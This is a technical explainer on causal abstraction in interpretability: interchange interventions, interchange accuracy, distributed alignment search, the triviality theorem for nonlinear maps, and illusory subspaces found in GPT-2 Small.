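τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network (the low-level model), H is the high-level model, and Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i on one or more whole groups of units. "Run" gives the values of all the variables in a model. The function τ translates the network's values into high-level ones, and ω translates the intervention into one on H. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the high-level model and run that model. Both sides must give the same high-level values.

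The map doesn't have to cover values that no input produces. For example, no input of 0s and 1s sets both h1 and h2 to 5. If we set them to 5 ourselves, the two units would be equal, but a would be 10 and the network would treat the first pair as different.

We can check every interchange intervention on this network. With 16 bases and 16 sources, there are 256 swaps of the first pair's units, 256 of the second pair's, and 4,096 that swap both from separate sources. After any swap, a and b are each still 0 or 1, so the table above covers every case. The network's answer always matches the high-level model's, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

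This abstraction drops the second layer, merges pairs of units into single variables, and merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different". Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment map reduces to these three kinds of simplification.

The example is unusually tidy because its designers chose the weights. Training tends to spread each variable over many shared units. In a network trained on this task, researchers found the algorithm only after rotating the activation space.

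### Interchange accuracy

A trained network will rarely match a high-level model under every intervention, so researchers measure how often it does. Suppose we make N swaps, the k-th with base bₖ and source sₖ. Then

interchange accuracy = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ L(bₖ ← sₖ) = H(bₖ ← sₖ) ]

where L(bₖ ← sₖ) is the network's answer after the swap, H(bₖ ← sₖ) is the high-level model's answer after the corresponding swap, and 1[ ] equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and the formula gives the ordinary rate of agreement between the two models. A network can score perfectly on that and still have imperfect interchange accuracy, as Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to the method.

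Because both models receive the same inputs, the source input fixes the variable's value in each, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the activations encode it. This works only if each activation value corresponds to a single high-level value. Matching B1 with h1 alone would fail, since h1 is 0 when the first pair is either (0, 0) or (0, 1).

The mistake would lower interchange accuracy, though perhaps by less than expected. The table shows the scores for B1 over all 256 swaps, and over the 128 in which the high-level model's answer changes.

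| Activations swapped | All swaps (%) | Swaps that should change the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 100 | 100 |
| h1 alone | 69 | 50 |
| a unit that the network ignores | 50 | 0 |

A unit that has no effect on the answer still scores 50 per cent, because in half of the swaps the source and base have the same value of B1 and the answer should not change. An interchange accuracy of 69 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many swaps should have changed the answer.

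The formula is also weaker than the definition of constructive abstraction, because it compares only the final answers, not the intermediate variables. If a high-level model included a variable that never affected its output, we could match that variable with any unit that has no effect on the network's output and still satisfy the formula. When there are several intermediate variables, we also need to swap them together, not just one at a time, because a wrong model can pass every individual swap and fail a joint one.

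### More than removal

Setting h1 and h2 to zero on every input deletes the first pair's relation from the example network and lowers its accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent. As with verb agreement, a network built to give the opposite answers would lose just as much accuracy on its own task. A swap distinguishes the two networks, because the same change in h1 and h2 turns a yes into a no in the example network and a no into a yes in the opposite one.

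A swap is a more demanding test when the stored result can take more values. Stanford AI Lab describes a network that adds three numbers and is hypothesized to add the first two first, storing their sum at some location. The base input is (1, 3, 5), which sums to 9, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), whose first two numbers sum to 9. Swapping the stored sum from the source into the base should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14. If the stored sum were deleted instead, the hypothesis would predict only that the output will be wrong. If the inputs are digits, the stored sum can take 19 values, and the hypothesis predicts an exact output for each of them with every possible third digit, which a network is unlikely to match in every case by accident.

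Swaps can also reveal information that a network carries but never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three numbers using three hidden units, which hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number. The output copies the total. A probe can read the partial sum perfectly from its unit, but swapping that unit's activation does not change the output. The network still outputs 9, where the hypothesis that it uses the partial sum predicts 14.

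The same contrast can arise between two directions in one activation. To swap only the component along a direction w, we compute

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · w)w

which moves the base activation along w until its component equals the source's. In the "same relation?" network, consider the plane formed by h1 and h2. The component along (1, 1)/√2 is proportional to a, so swapping it changes the answer exactly as the high-level model predicts. The component along (1, −1)/√2 is proportional to x1 − x2. A probe could use it to tell which of the two objects has the higher number, but swapping it never changes the answer, because the later layers depend only on a and b. Both directions carry information about the first pair, and only (1, 1)/√2 has a functional role in the task.

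### The input side and the output side

Interchange interventions test the input side of a functional role by varying the source. If h1 and h2 carry the first pair's relation, sources beginning (0, 0) and (1, 1) should have the same effect on a given base, because the two values in the first pair match in both cases. Sources beginning (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both have the opposite effect, and the source's second pair should make no difference. Comparing these effects shows which differences between inputs affect the later layers through these units. It doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the relation, because the swap copies their finished result.

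Varying the base tests how the value affects the output. Setting the first pair's units to "different" produces the answer "no" if the two items in the base's second pair are the same and "yes" if they are different. The value has no fixed effect on the answer, just as Ludwig says a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. The rule for combining the value with the second pair's relation does stay constant, but we can only see it by trying the same value in many bases.

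A swap can also make a network misrepresent its input, which is relevant to Harding's third criterion. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which an intervention sets B2 to "different" for two smiling faces. If the other pair's relation is correct, the wrong value of B2 will make the final answer wrong. After the swap in our example, the network likewise gives the wrong answer for (0, 0, 1, 1) because its units carry "different" for a pair that is the same. An idle unit could also carry the wrong value, but that would not explain any errors.

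### An early demonstration in language

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task in which the right algorithm was known but the networks had learned their own weights. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were artificial and full of quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The researchers chose the hardest split of the data, where the training examples contain just enough information to solve the test examples.

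They fine-tuned BERT on this task and trained a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, from scratch. BERT got 88.5 per cent of the test examples right and the BiLSTM 46.3 per cent. An earlier network, built for the task with the algorithm's structure wired in, had reached 80.2 per cent. BERT's score raised the question of whether it had learned something like the algorithm on its own.

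The algorithm works up a tree. It finds the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences. At the subject, for instance, it might find that "baker" is more general than "angry baker".

A swap can test whether a network uses that relation. Suppose the base pair is "every baker eats bread" and "every angry baker eats bread", where the first sentence entails the second. The source pair is "some angry baker eats bread" and "some baker eats bread", which is also an entailment, but has the more specific phrase in the premise. Moving the source's subject relation into the base should produce the answer "neither", since a claim about every angry baker doesn't entail the same claim about every baker. As with the better source in the "same relation?" network, the algorithm predicts an answer that differs from both inputs'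 original answers.

Geiger and colleagues tested 14 intermediate steps of the algorithm in BERT. For each step, they made a simplified high-level model with that step as its only intermediate variable, then looked for a matching activation. Searching every possible location would have taken too long, so they tried selected word positions in 11 of BERT's layers. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. At each location, they tried every ordered pair of these examples as base and source, for a million swaps per location.

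They didn't expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest subset of the 1,000 examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. At least one swap in the subset also had to be "impactful", meaning that it changed the high-level model's answer. For almost all the steps, they found such a subset for BERT that covered a substantial share of the examples. The BiLSTM's subsets were much smaller. For the relation between the two object phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the premise's object.

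They also trained probes to read the same relations, using 12,800 examples. The probes could find the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, even after the researchers corrected for how well the same kind of probe could learn arbitrary labels. The swaps worked at only a few of these locations, so probes alone would not have shown where the network held the relation in a form that affected the answer as the algorithm predicts.

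The experiment is better evidence about where BERT uses these relations than about how closely it follows the whole algorithm. Choosing the largest successful subset after seeing the results favours the hypothesis. The subset also needs only one swap that should change the answer, so a large subset could consist mostly of swaps that should change nothing, and those succeed even at a location the network ignores. The map of success rates across locations avoids the second problem because it counts only swaps that should change the answer. The comparison with the BiLSTM also helps, because both networks went through the same search.

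Training also encouraged BERT to follow the algorithm. Alongside the full sentences, the researchers trained it on matching phrases labeled with the correct relation, and without these extra examples its test accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent. We would therefore expect BERT to be able to compute the relations. The swaps add evidence that it computes them as an intermediate step in reaching its answer about a full sentence.

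### Causal scrubbing

A related method tests what a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts, like causal abstraction, with a small computational graph matched to parts of a network. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with its value on a randomly chosen input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts that should not matter take their values from any input in the dataset. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. In the "same relation?" network with base (0, 0, 1, 1), we could take h1 and h2 from any input whose first two values match, take h3 and h4 from another input whose last two values match, and expect the answer to remain yes. An interchange test would also use sources with pairs that don't match, and check whether the answer changes when the hypothesis predicts it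 should.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, and to a two-layer language model that continues repeated patterns in text. The method uses resampled values rather than zeros or averages, because zeros and averages can put a network into states it never normally enters and have unpredictable effects. In our example network, setting h1 and h2 to zero makes the network treat every first pair as the same. Setting them to their averages, 0.25 each, makes a = 0.5, and the network treats every first pair as different. Accuracy is 50 per cent either way, but the errors fall on opposite inputs. Resampling from the whole dataset lets the relation vary as it normally does and breaks only its connection with the current input.

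Causal scrubbing makes only the replacements that the hypothesis permits. A hypothesis under which every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. The method also compares average performance before and after the replacements, so gains on some inputs can hide losses on others. Interchange accuracy scores each swap separately, so its errors cannot cancel this way.

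## Learning where a variable is stored

Variables were easy to match with units in the "same relation?" network because its designers had given each pair of objects its own units. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which activations carry a variable, so researchers learn the alignment map from data. The main question is how flexible the map should be. A map that is too rigid will miss variables the network uses, and one that is too flexible can match the network with an algorithm it doesn't follow.

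### Variables spread across neurons

A layer usually reads the previous layer's activation through weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out the component along any direction as easily as the value of a single neuron. Training therefore has little reason to give each variable its own neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the consequences with a network that has two hidden units. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. The units are

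h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and the network answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | no |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |

Suppose we hypothesize that h1 stores the first input and h2 the second. With base (0, 1), copying h1 from either source, (1, 0) or (1, 1), should change the answer to yes, since the first input is 1 in both. Copying it from (1, 0) gives 0.94 + 0.94 = 1.88, which is a yes, but copying it from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is a no. Because h1 depends on both inputs, copying it also transfers information about the source's second input.

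The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so the first input lies along the direction d = (0.94, 0.34). If we swap the component along d instead of h1, both sources move the base activation to (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is yes. The network carries the first input separately from the second, but a search restricted to neurons would never find it.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns such directions. We choose a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates for each variable. An orthogonal matrix R maps each activation h to new coordinates Rh. It only rotates or reflects the space, so it preserves lengths and angles and loses no information. To swap a variable, we rotate the base and source activations, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotate the result back, and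 run the later layers.

If the variable has one coordinate, with direction d, the whole procedure reduces to

h′ = h_base + d dᵀ(h_source − h_base)

This is the formula we used earlier to swap a component, with the product (h_source − h_base) · d written as dᵀ(h_source − h_base). The only difference is that we now have to find d. For a variable with several coordinates, we replace d with a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

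At first R is arbitrary and the swaps will mostly fail. For each pair of a base bₖ and a source sₖ, the high-level model predicts an answer yₖ, and we measure how much probability the network gives that answer after the swap:

loss = −(1/N) Σₖ log p(yₖ | bₖ ← sₖ)

We adjust R to reduce this loss using gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, while keeping the network's weights fixed. We then measure interchange accuracy on pairs we did not use to learn R.

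Distributed alignment search learns from the answers that the network should give after a swap, so it favours directions that affect the output in the predicted way, whereas a probe finds whatever direction best predicts the variable's labels. The search is also much faster than trying groups of neurons one by one. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every choice of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 19 years, while their search took under nine minutes.

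### Early results

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the "same relation?" task, which they call hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector of four numbers, and the network answered correctly even for objects absent from its training data. They then compared several hypotheses about the network's internal variables. The table gives interchange accuracy in per cent, where chance is about 50.

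| Hypothesis and search | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' relations, 8 coordinates each | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Both pairs' relations, 1 coordinate each | 88 | 51 | 50 |
| First pair's relation only, 8 coordinates | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| First object's identity, 8 coordinates | 52 | 53 | 51 |
| Both pairs' relations, groups of neurons | 60 | 56 | 52 |

With eight coordinates for each relation, the search found a perfect match in the first layer, where the search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent. A network trained by gradient descent had learned the algorithm that psychologists proposed for people. The low scores for the first object's identity show that the search could not make just any variable fit.

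These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), but measured accuracy on held-out pairs. They also found that rotations worked better in the earlier layers than in the last one.

Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues scaled up the method in *Interpretability at Scale*, using a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and asked it whether a price lay between two limits. They found that Alpaca's behaviour matched an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. Alpaca is small and weak by today's standards, but the study showed that the search was practical on a general-purpose language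 model, not only on small networks built for one task.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Searching only for rotations assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through activation space. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is weaker than assuming that each variable has its own neurons, since a neuron is just one possible direction. Probes, methods for erasing concepts and most work on causal abstraction rely on this hypothesis.

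Many variables probably have a linear code, since later layers can easily read one and researchers have found linear codes for sentiment, syntax, factual recall and much else. But most layers also apply nonlinear functions, so some variables may not have a linear code. Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store a sequence of symbols in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. Language models can also arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle fits in a plane, so a rotation can still find it with two coordinates, but no single direction can capture the circular order, in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday.

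In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues report that they know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model encodes nonlinearly. This is weak evidence that none exist, because nearly all searches have used linear tools, so it is natural to try more flexible maps.

### When the map does the computing

With a flexible map, we can find an algorithm in a network that does not use it. An example from Geiger and colleagues can be adapted into a network for the "same relation?" task with two internal units, p and q. Unit p is 1 if the first pair match and 0 otherwise, and q is 1 if the final answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The output copies q and does not depend on p. A probe would find the first pair's relation in p, but swapping p would not change the answer.

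Now suppose we allow a nonlinear map with the coordinates

B1 = p

B2 = 1 if p = q, and 0 otherwise

The answer is yes exactly when the two pairs have the same relation, so B2 always equals the second pair's relation. When both pairs in the base match, p = q = 1 and B1 = B2 = 1. If the source's first pair does not match, the swap sets B1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 1. Mapping these coordinates back to an activation sets p to 0 and makes q equal to p, so q becomes 0 and the answer is no. The high-level model also predicts no, and it matches the network on every possible swap.

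The network passes the test perfectly, though its output still does not depend on p. The answer changed because the map computed a new value for q when it translated the swapped coordinates back, so the comparison between the two relations took place in the map.

A swap along one direction cannot do this. Suppose the first pair matches in two bases, one with q = 1 and the other with q = 0, but does not match in the source. The algorithm requires the swap to change the first base's answer to no and the second's to yes. But swapping along one direction from the same source never leaves the first base with a lower q than the second, so it can't reverse both answers.

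### The triviality theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can nearly always manage this trick. Given any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it, some invertible map makes every interchange intervention on the network match the algorithm, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
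- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
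- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The set of possible inputs is countable, so the set of activations they produce is too. A single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each of these activations new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole activation. The coordinate assigned to B1 then determines B1's value, along with everything else about the input.

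A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. Unless the two activations are the same, no ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. The combined coordinates are enough to determine the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore act as a very large lookup table, sending each combination to an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

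The assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one. They acknowledge that the third can fail, since some models may be unable to predict certain words whatever their activations. Still, a perfect score under an unrestricted map is almost no evidence of how a network works, because every algorithm for the task could get one.

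### Untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. They could make this map more complex by adding layers or widening them.

In the trained "same relation?" network, the nonlinear map reached an interchange accuracy close to 100 per cent in all three layers, including the last, where rotations had failed. With the most complex map, accuracy was also above 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm.

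Sutter and colleagues next tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. With the nonlinear map, untrained models of all four sizes reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy.

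These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can perform the task. An untrained model can't, and the two smallest Pythia models still couldn't by the end of training. The map itself must have supplied much of the ability to do the task.

Rotations, by contrast, came close to a perfect score in the largest model only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this means the network uses a linear code, but they say they can't justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

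Geiger and colleagues found early hints of this in 2023 when they searched for rotations in untrained networks. The search could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was many times larger than the 16-number input, because there were then so many random directions to search. Modern language models have thousands of dimensions in each layer, so comparison with an untrained network is a useful control even for linear searches.

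### Overfitting and generalisation

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it must be built in advance to handle every combination of activations. In one experiment, they tested whether the "same relation?" network stores the first object's identity. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map scored over 99 per cent on those same examples. With 1.28 million, it could no longer memorise them all and scored at most 55 per cent.

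Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps. This holds for the first-object hypothesis, but for the other hypotheses the maps did well on pairs not used in training. Overfitting in the usual sense therefore can't explain all the high scores, and Sutter and colleagues do not settle why these maps generalised.

The way the researchers divided the data may be part of the answer. In the main experiment with Pythia, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the two sets had no names in common, the nonlinear map found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model it still scored 100 per cent, and the rotation also did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had probably learned to steer it towards particular names, which doesn't help with new ones.

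This test separates the trained model from the untrained one better than the ordinary held-out score does, though the result comes from only one task and one model. Success on new names is evidence against memorisation, but a flexible map trained on enough names might learn a general method of its own that also works on new ones.

Researchers had a similar argument about probes several years earlier. A complex probe can learn to compute a property instead of reading it from the activations, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be. One of their remedies, which also applies to learned maps, is to run the same search on a control task with arbitrary answers and trust a map only if it does much better on the real task.

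### Implementation without explanation

In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the definition. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes the algorithm an abstraction of it. Even a very strange map gives us control, because we can use it to find which changes to the network will set B1 to "different" while leaving B2 alone. Someone who thinks of causal explanation purely in terms of control and what would happen under interventions has no grounds to object.

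Geiger and colleagues do not think that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem decades ago, arguing that under a loose enough mapping, ordinary physical systems would count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They argue that we usually want to know not only how a network handles a fixed list of inputs, but also what it will do with new inputs, on vaguely defined tasks, or after further training such as fine-tuning.

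Suppose a child can do the "same relation?" task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child does the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows. The lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof gives no basis for this prediction, because it contains nothing about arrows until someone adds them. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task. For instance, a model asked whether a price lies between two limits might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

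The reply preserves the definition but loses much of what people want from an interchange test. In the network with units p and q, the flexible map lets us control the answer perfectly, even though the network does not use p. By Harding's use criterion, p does not represent the first pair's relation for this task. Anyone who claims that a network uses a variable must therefore defend the choice of map as well as report the score.

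### More than one explanation

Restricting the map to rotations does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a network and a high-level model can have more than one alignment map between them.

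This happens in the hand-built "same relation?" network. Replacing the base's h1 and h2 with the source's transfers the first pair's relation to the base. Replacing the raw inputs x1 and x2 instead always changes the answer in the same way, although the network hasn't compared the two objects at that point. Interchange accuracy is therefore 100 per cent in both places, but only h1 and h2 hold the relation itself.

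Geiger and colleagues found a real example of this in their 2023 study of distributed alignment search. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word. "She is holding a rose" entails "She is holding a flower", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two words matched BERT perfectly in layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable.

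They then used a second rotation to search inside the subspace for the word relation, and found that they could swap the identity of a single word with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The original test couldn't distinguish these cases, because swapping both words also swaps their relation. In the "same relation?" network, they searched for the first object inside the subspace for the first pair's relation, and accuracy was only 51 per cent, so that network had stored the relation without the objects.

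*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. The alignment map specifies the location, so a claim about location is only as strong as the reasons for choosing that map.

### What this means for a single direction

A claim that one direction, d, carries a variable uses about the most restrictive map possible. The triviality theorem does not apply to it, because the proof needs a map that can send each combination of coordinates anywhere, whereas a swap along d can only move the activation along one line. A high score is therefore harder to get and is stronger evidence for the claim, but a low score is less informative, since the variable may occupy several directions or have a nonlinear code. In the "same relation?"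 experiment, using one coordinate per relation gave a score of 88 per cent, and using eight gave 100.

If the search uses several coordinates, it identifies a subspace but no particular direction within it. Rotating the coordinates inside that subspace leaves every swap unchanged, so we can't pick one and call it the variable's direction. To find a single direction, we would have to rerun the search with only one coordinate.

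Even a single direction can pass the test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but connects to nothing later in the model. The model behaves exactly as before, and the subject's gender has no effect on the verb.

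To see what a search could find there, suppose that the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that the component along the number direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Written as (gender, number), the activation is (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". Swapping gender alone from "the woman" into "the man" leaves the verb singular, and so does swapping number alone, since both subjects are singular. But take the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The source and base differ by (4, 0), and the swap formula gives

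h′ = (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The number component is now 1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". This happens because the swap read the difference in gender from one direction and added it to another, and only the second direction affects the verb. The result could wrongly suggest that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It differs from a dormant pathway, which has no effect until an intervention activates it, because here the number direction has its usual effect on ordinary inputs. They report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in pretrained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. The maps they used were linear but slightly more flexible than rotations, and they argue that rotations are vulnerable to the same problem.

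In the example, we could expose the parasite by splitting d into its gender and number parts and swapping each one separately. In a real model, we don't know the two parts in advance, but a probe for the concept gives us a candidate for one of them. We can remove that part from d and repeat the swaps with what remains. It also helps to check whether the model's answers without interventions ever depend on the variable as hypothesized. The model in the example never writes "are" after "the woman", so we should doubt the result even if interchange accuracy is high.

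Searching many candidate locations can also inflate accuracy. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a direction has 767 adjustable numbers, and researchers often try many layers and positions before reporting the best. They should choose the location on one set of pairs and measure accuracy on another with different words. They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and for a variable that the network has no reason to use. If the direction for grammatical number scores 95 per cent and the direction for an irrelevant variable scores 90, most of the success is due to the search. Refitting a map after fine-tuning carries the same risk, because the search can find a new direction that works even if the old one has lost its role.

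## When the intervention itself produces the effect

A parasite feature takes a difference from one direction and adds it to another, which either already affects the output on ordinary inputs or is never activated by them. The swap then changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use, but the result looks the same as if the experiment had found a variable's direction.

### A three-unit network

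Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a minimal example. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden units and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

Unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. Unit h2 is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only h3 carries x to the output.

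Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, so their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by (4, 0, 4), and swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had swapped h3.

| Direction swapped | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
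| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the diagonal direction gives the right output for every base and source, so its interchange accuracy is 100 per cent. The swap adds half the difference in h1 between source and base to h2, and h2's output weight of 2 doubles this to the full difference. A direction closer to h1 captures more of the difference but passes a smaller share of it to h2, and Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mix of the two has the largest effect.

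### The same effect in GPT-2

Trained language models have plenty of room for such combinations, especially in their MLP layers. An MLP layer expands an activation into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix that shortens the list. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changes to the hidden values within the null space have no effect on anything later in the model. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the matrix's row space.

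To test for this, Makelov and colleagues split a direction v into two perpendicular parts, v = v_null + v_row, where later layers ignore v_null, and repeat the swap along v_row alone. If v carries the variable to the output, the effect should change little. If v works like the diagonal in the three-unit network, most of the effect should disappear. They also check which part varies more with the variable.

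They tried this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the Pythia experiments. The source and base differed only in the order of the first two names. Swapping the variable that records this order should make the model answer with the name of the giver, who is mentioned twice in the sentence, instead of the correct name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

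Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP layer's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the difference between the logits of the correct and the repeated name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the swap removed the model's preference for the correct name, and a negative value means the swap strengthened it.

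| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its row-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its null-space part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its row-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP direction nearly halves the logit difference, but most of this effect depends on its null-space part, which has no effect by itself. Swapping the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when reduced to its row-space part, defined here as the part that the three main heads using the signal can read. Its cosine similarity to the direction those heads' attention is most sensitive to is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

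The test sentences already used new names, objects, places and wording, so testing on new examples would not have revealed the problem with the MLP direction. A larger subspace did not help either. With 100 dimensions, the fall in the MLP layer was 62 per cent, and most of it again depended on the null space.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. The layer receives the variable through the residual stream, so its hidden values vary with it even if the layer does nothing useful with it. Some other combination of hidden values can write to the direction that the later component reads. Adding this combination to one that varies with the variable gives a direction that seems to carry the variable. The researchers also ran the search on an MLP layer with random weights, adding the change it produced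 to the real layer's output. They found a direction with an even larger effect than the original one.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the diagnostic would also reject h3, the unit that really carries x. Raising h3 by 0.8 and lowering h2 by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged, so the null space contains more than h1. The direction of h3 therefore splits into

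(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

where the first part is in the null space. When they swap along the second part alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

That figure depends on leaving the second part shorter than a unit vector. If we rescale it to length one, the swap gives the full output of 5, contrary to the prediction in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would increase the loss. But the diagonal direction does equally well after rescaling, because only one direction affects the output in this network and both row-space parts lie along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice the share that h3 keeps. Either way, the diagnostic cannot identify h3 in the example used to motivate it.

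It is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions and different directions can have different row-space parts. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts, so a short vector doesn't explain the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. But they are right that nothing prevents natural activations from varying along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may have a large null-space part.

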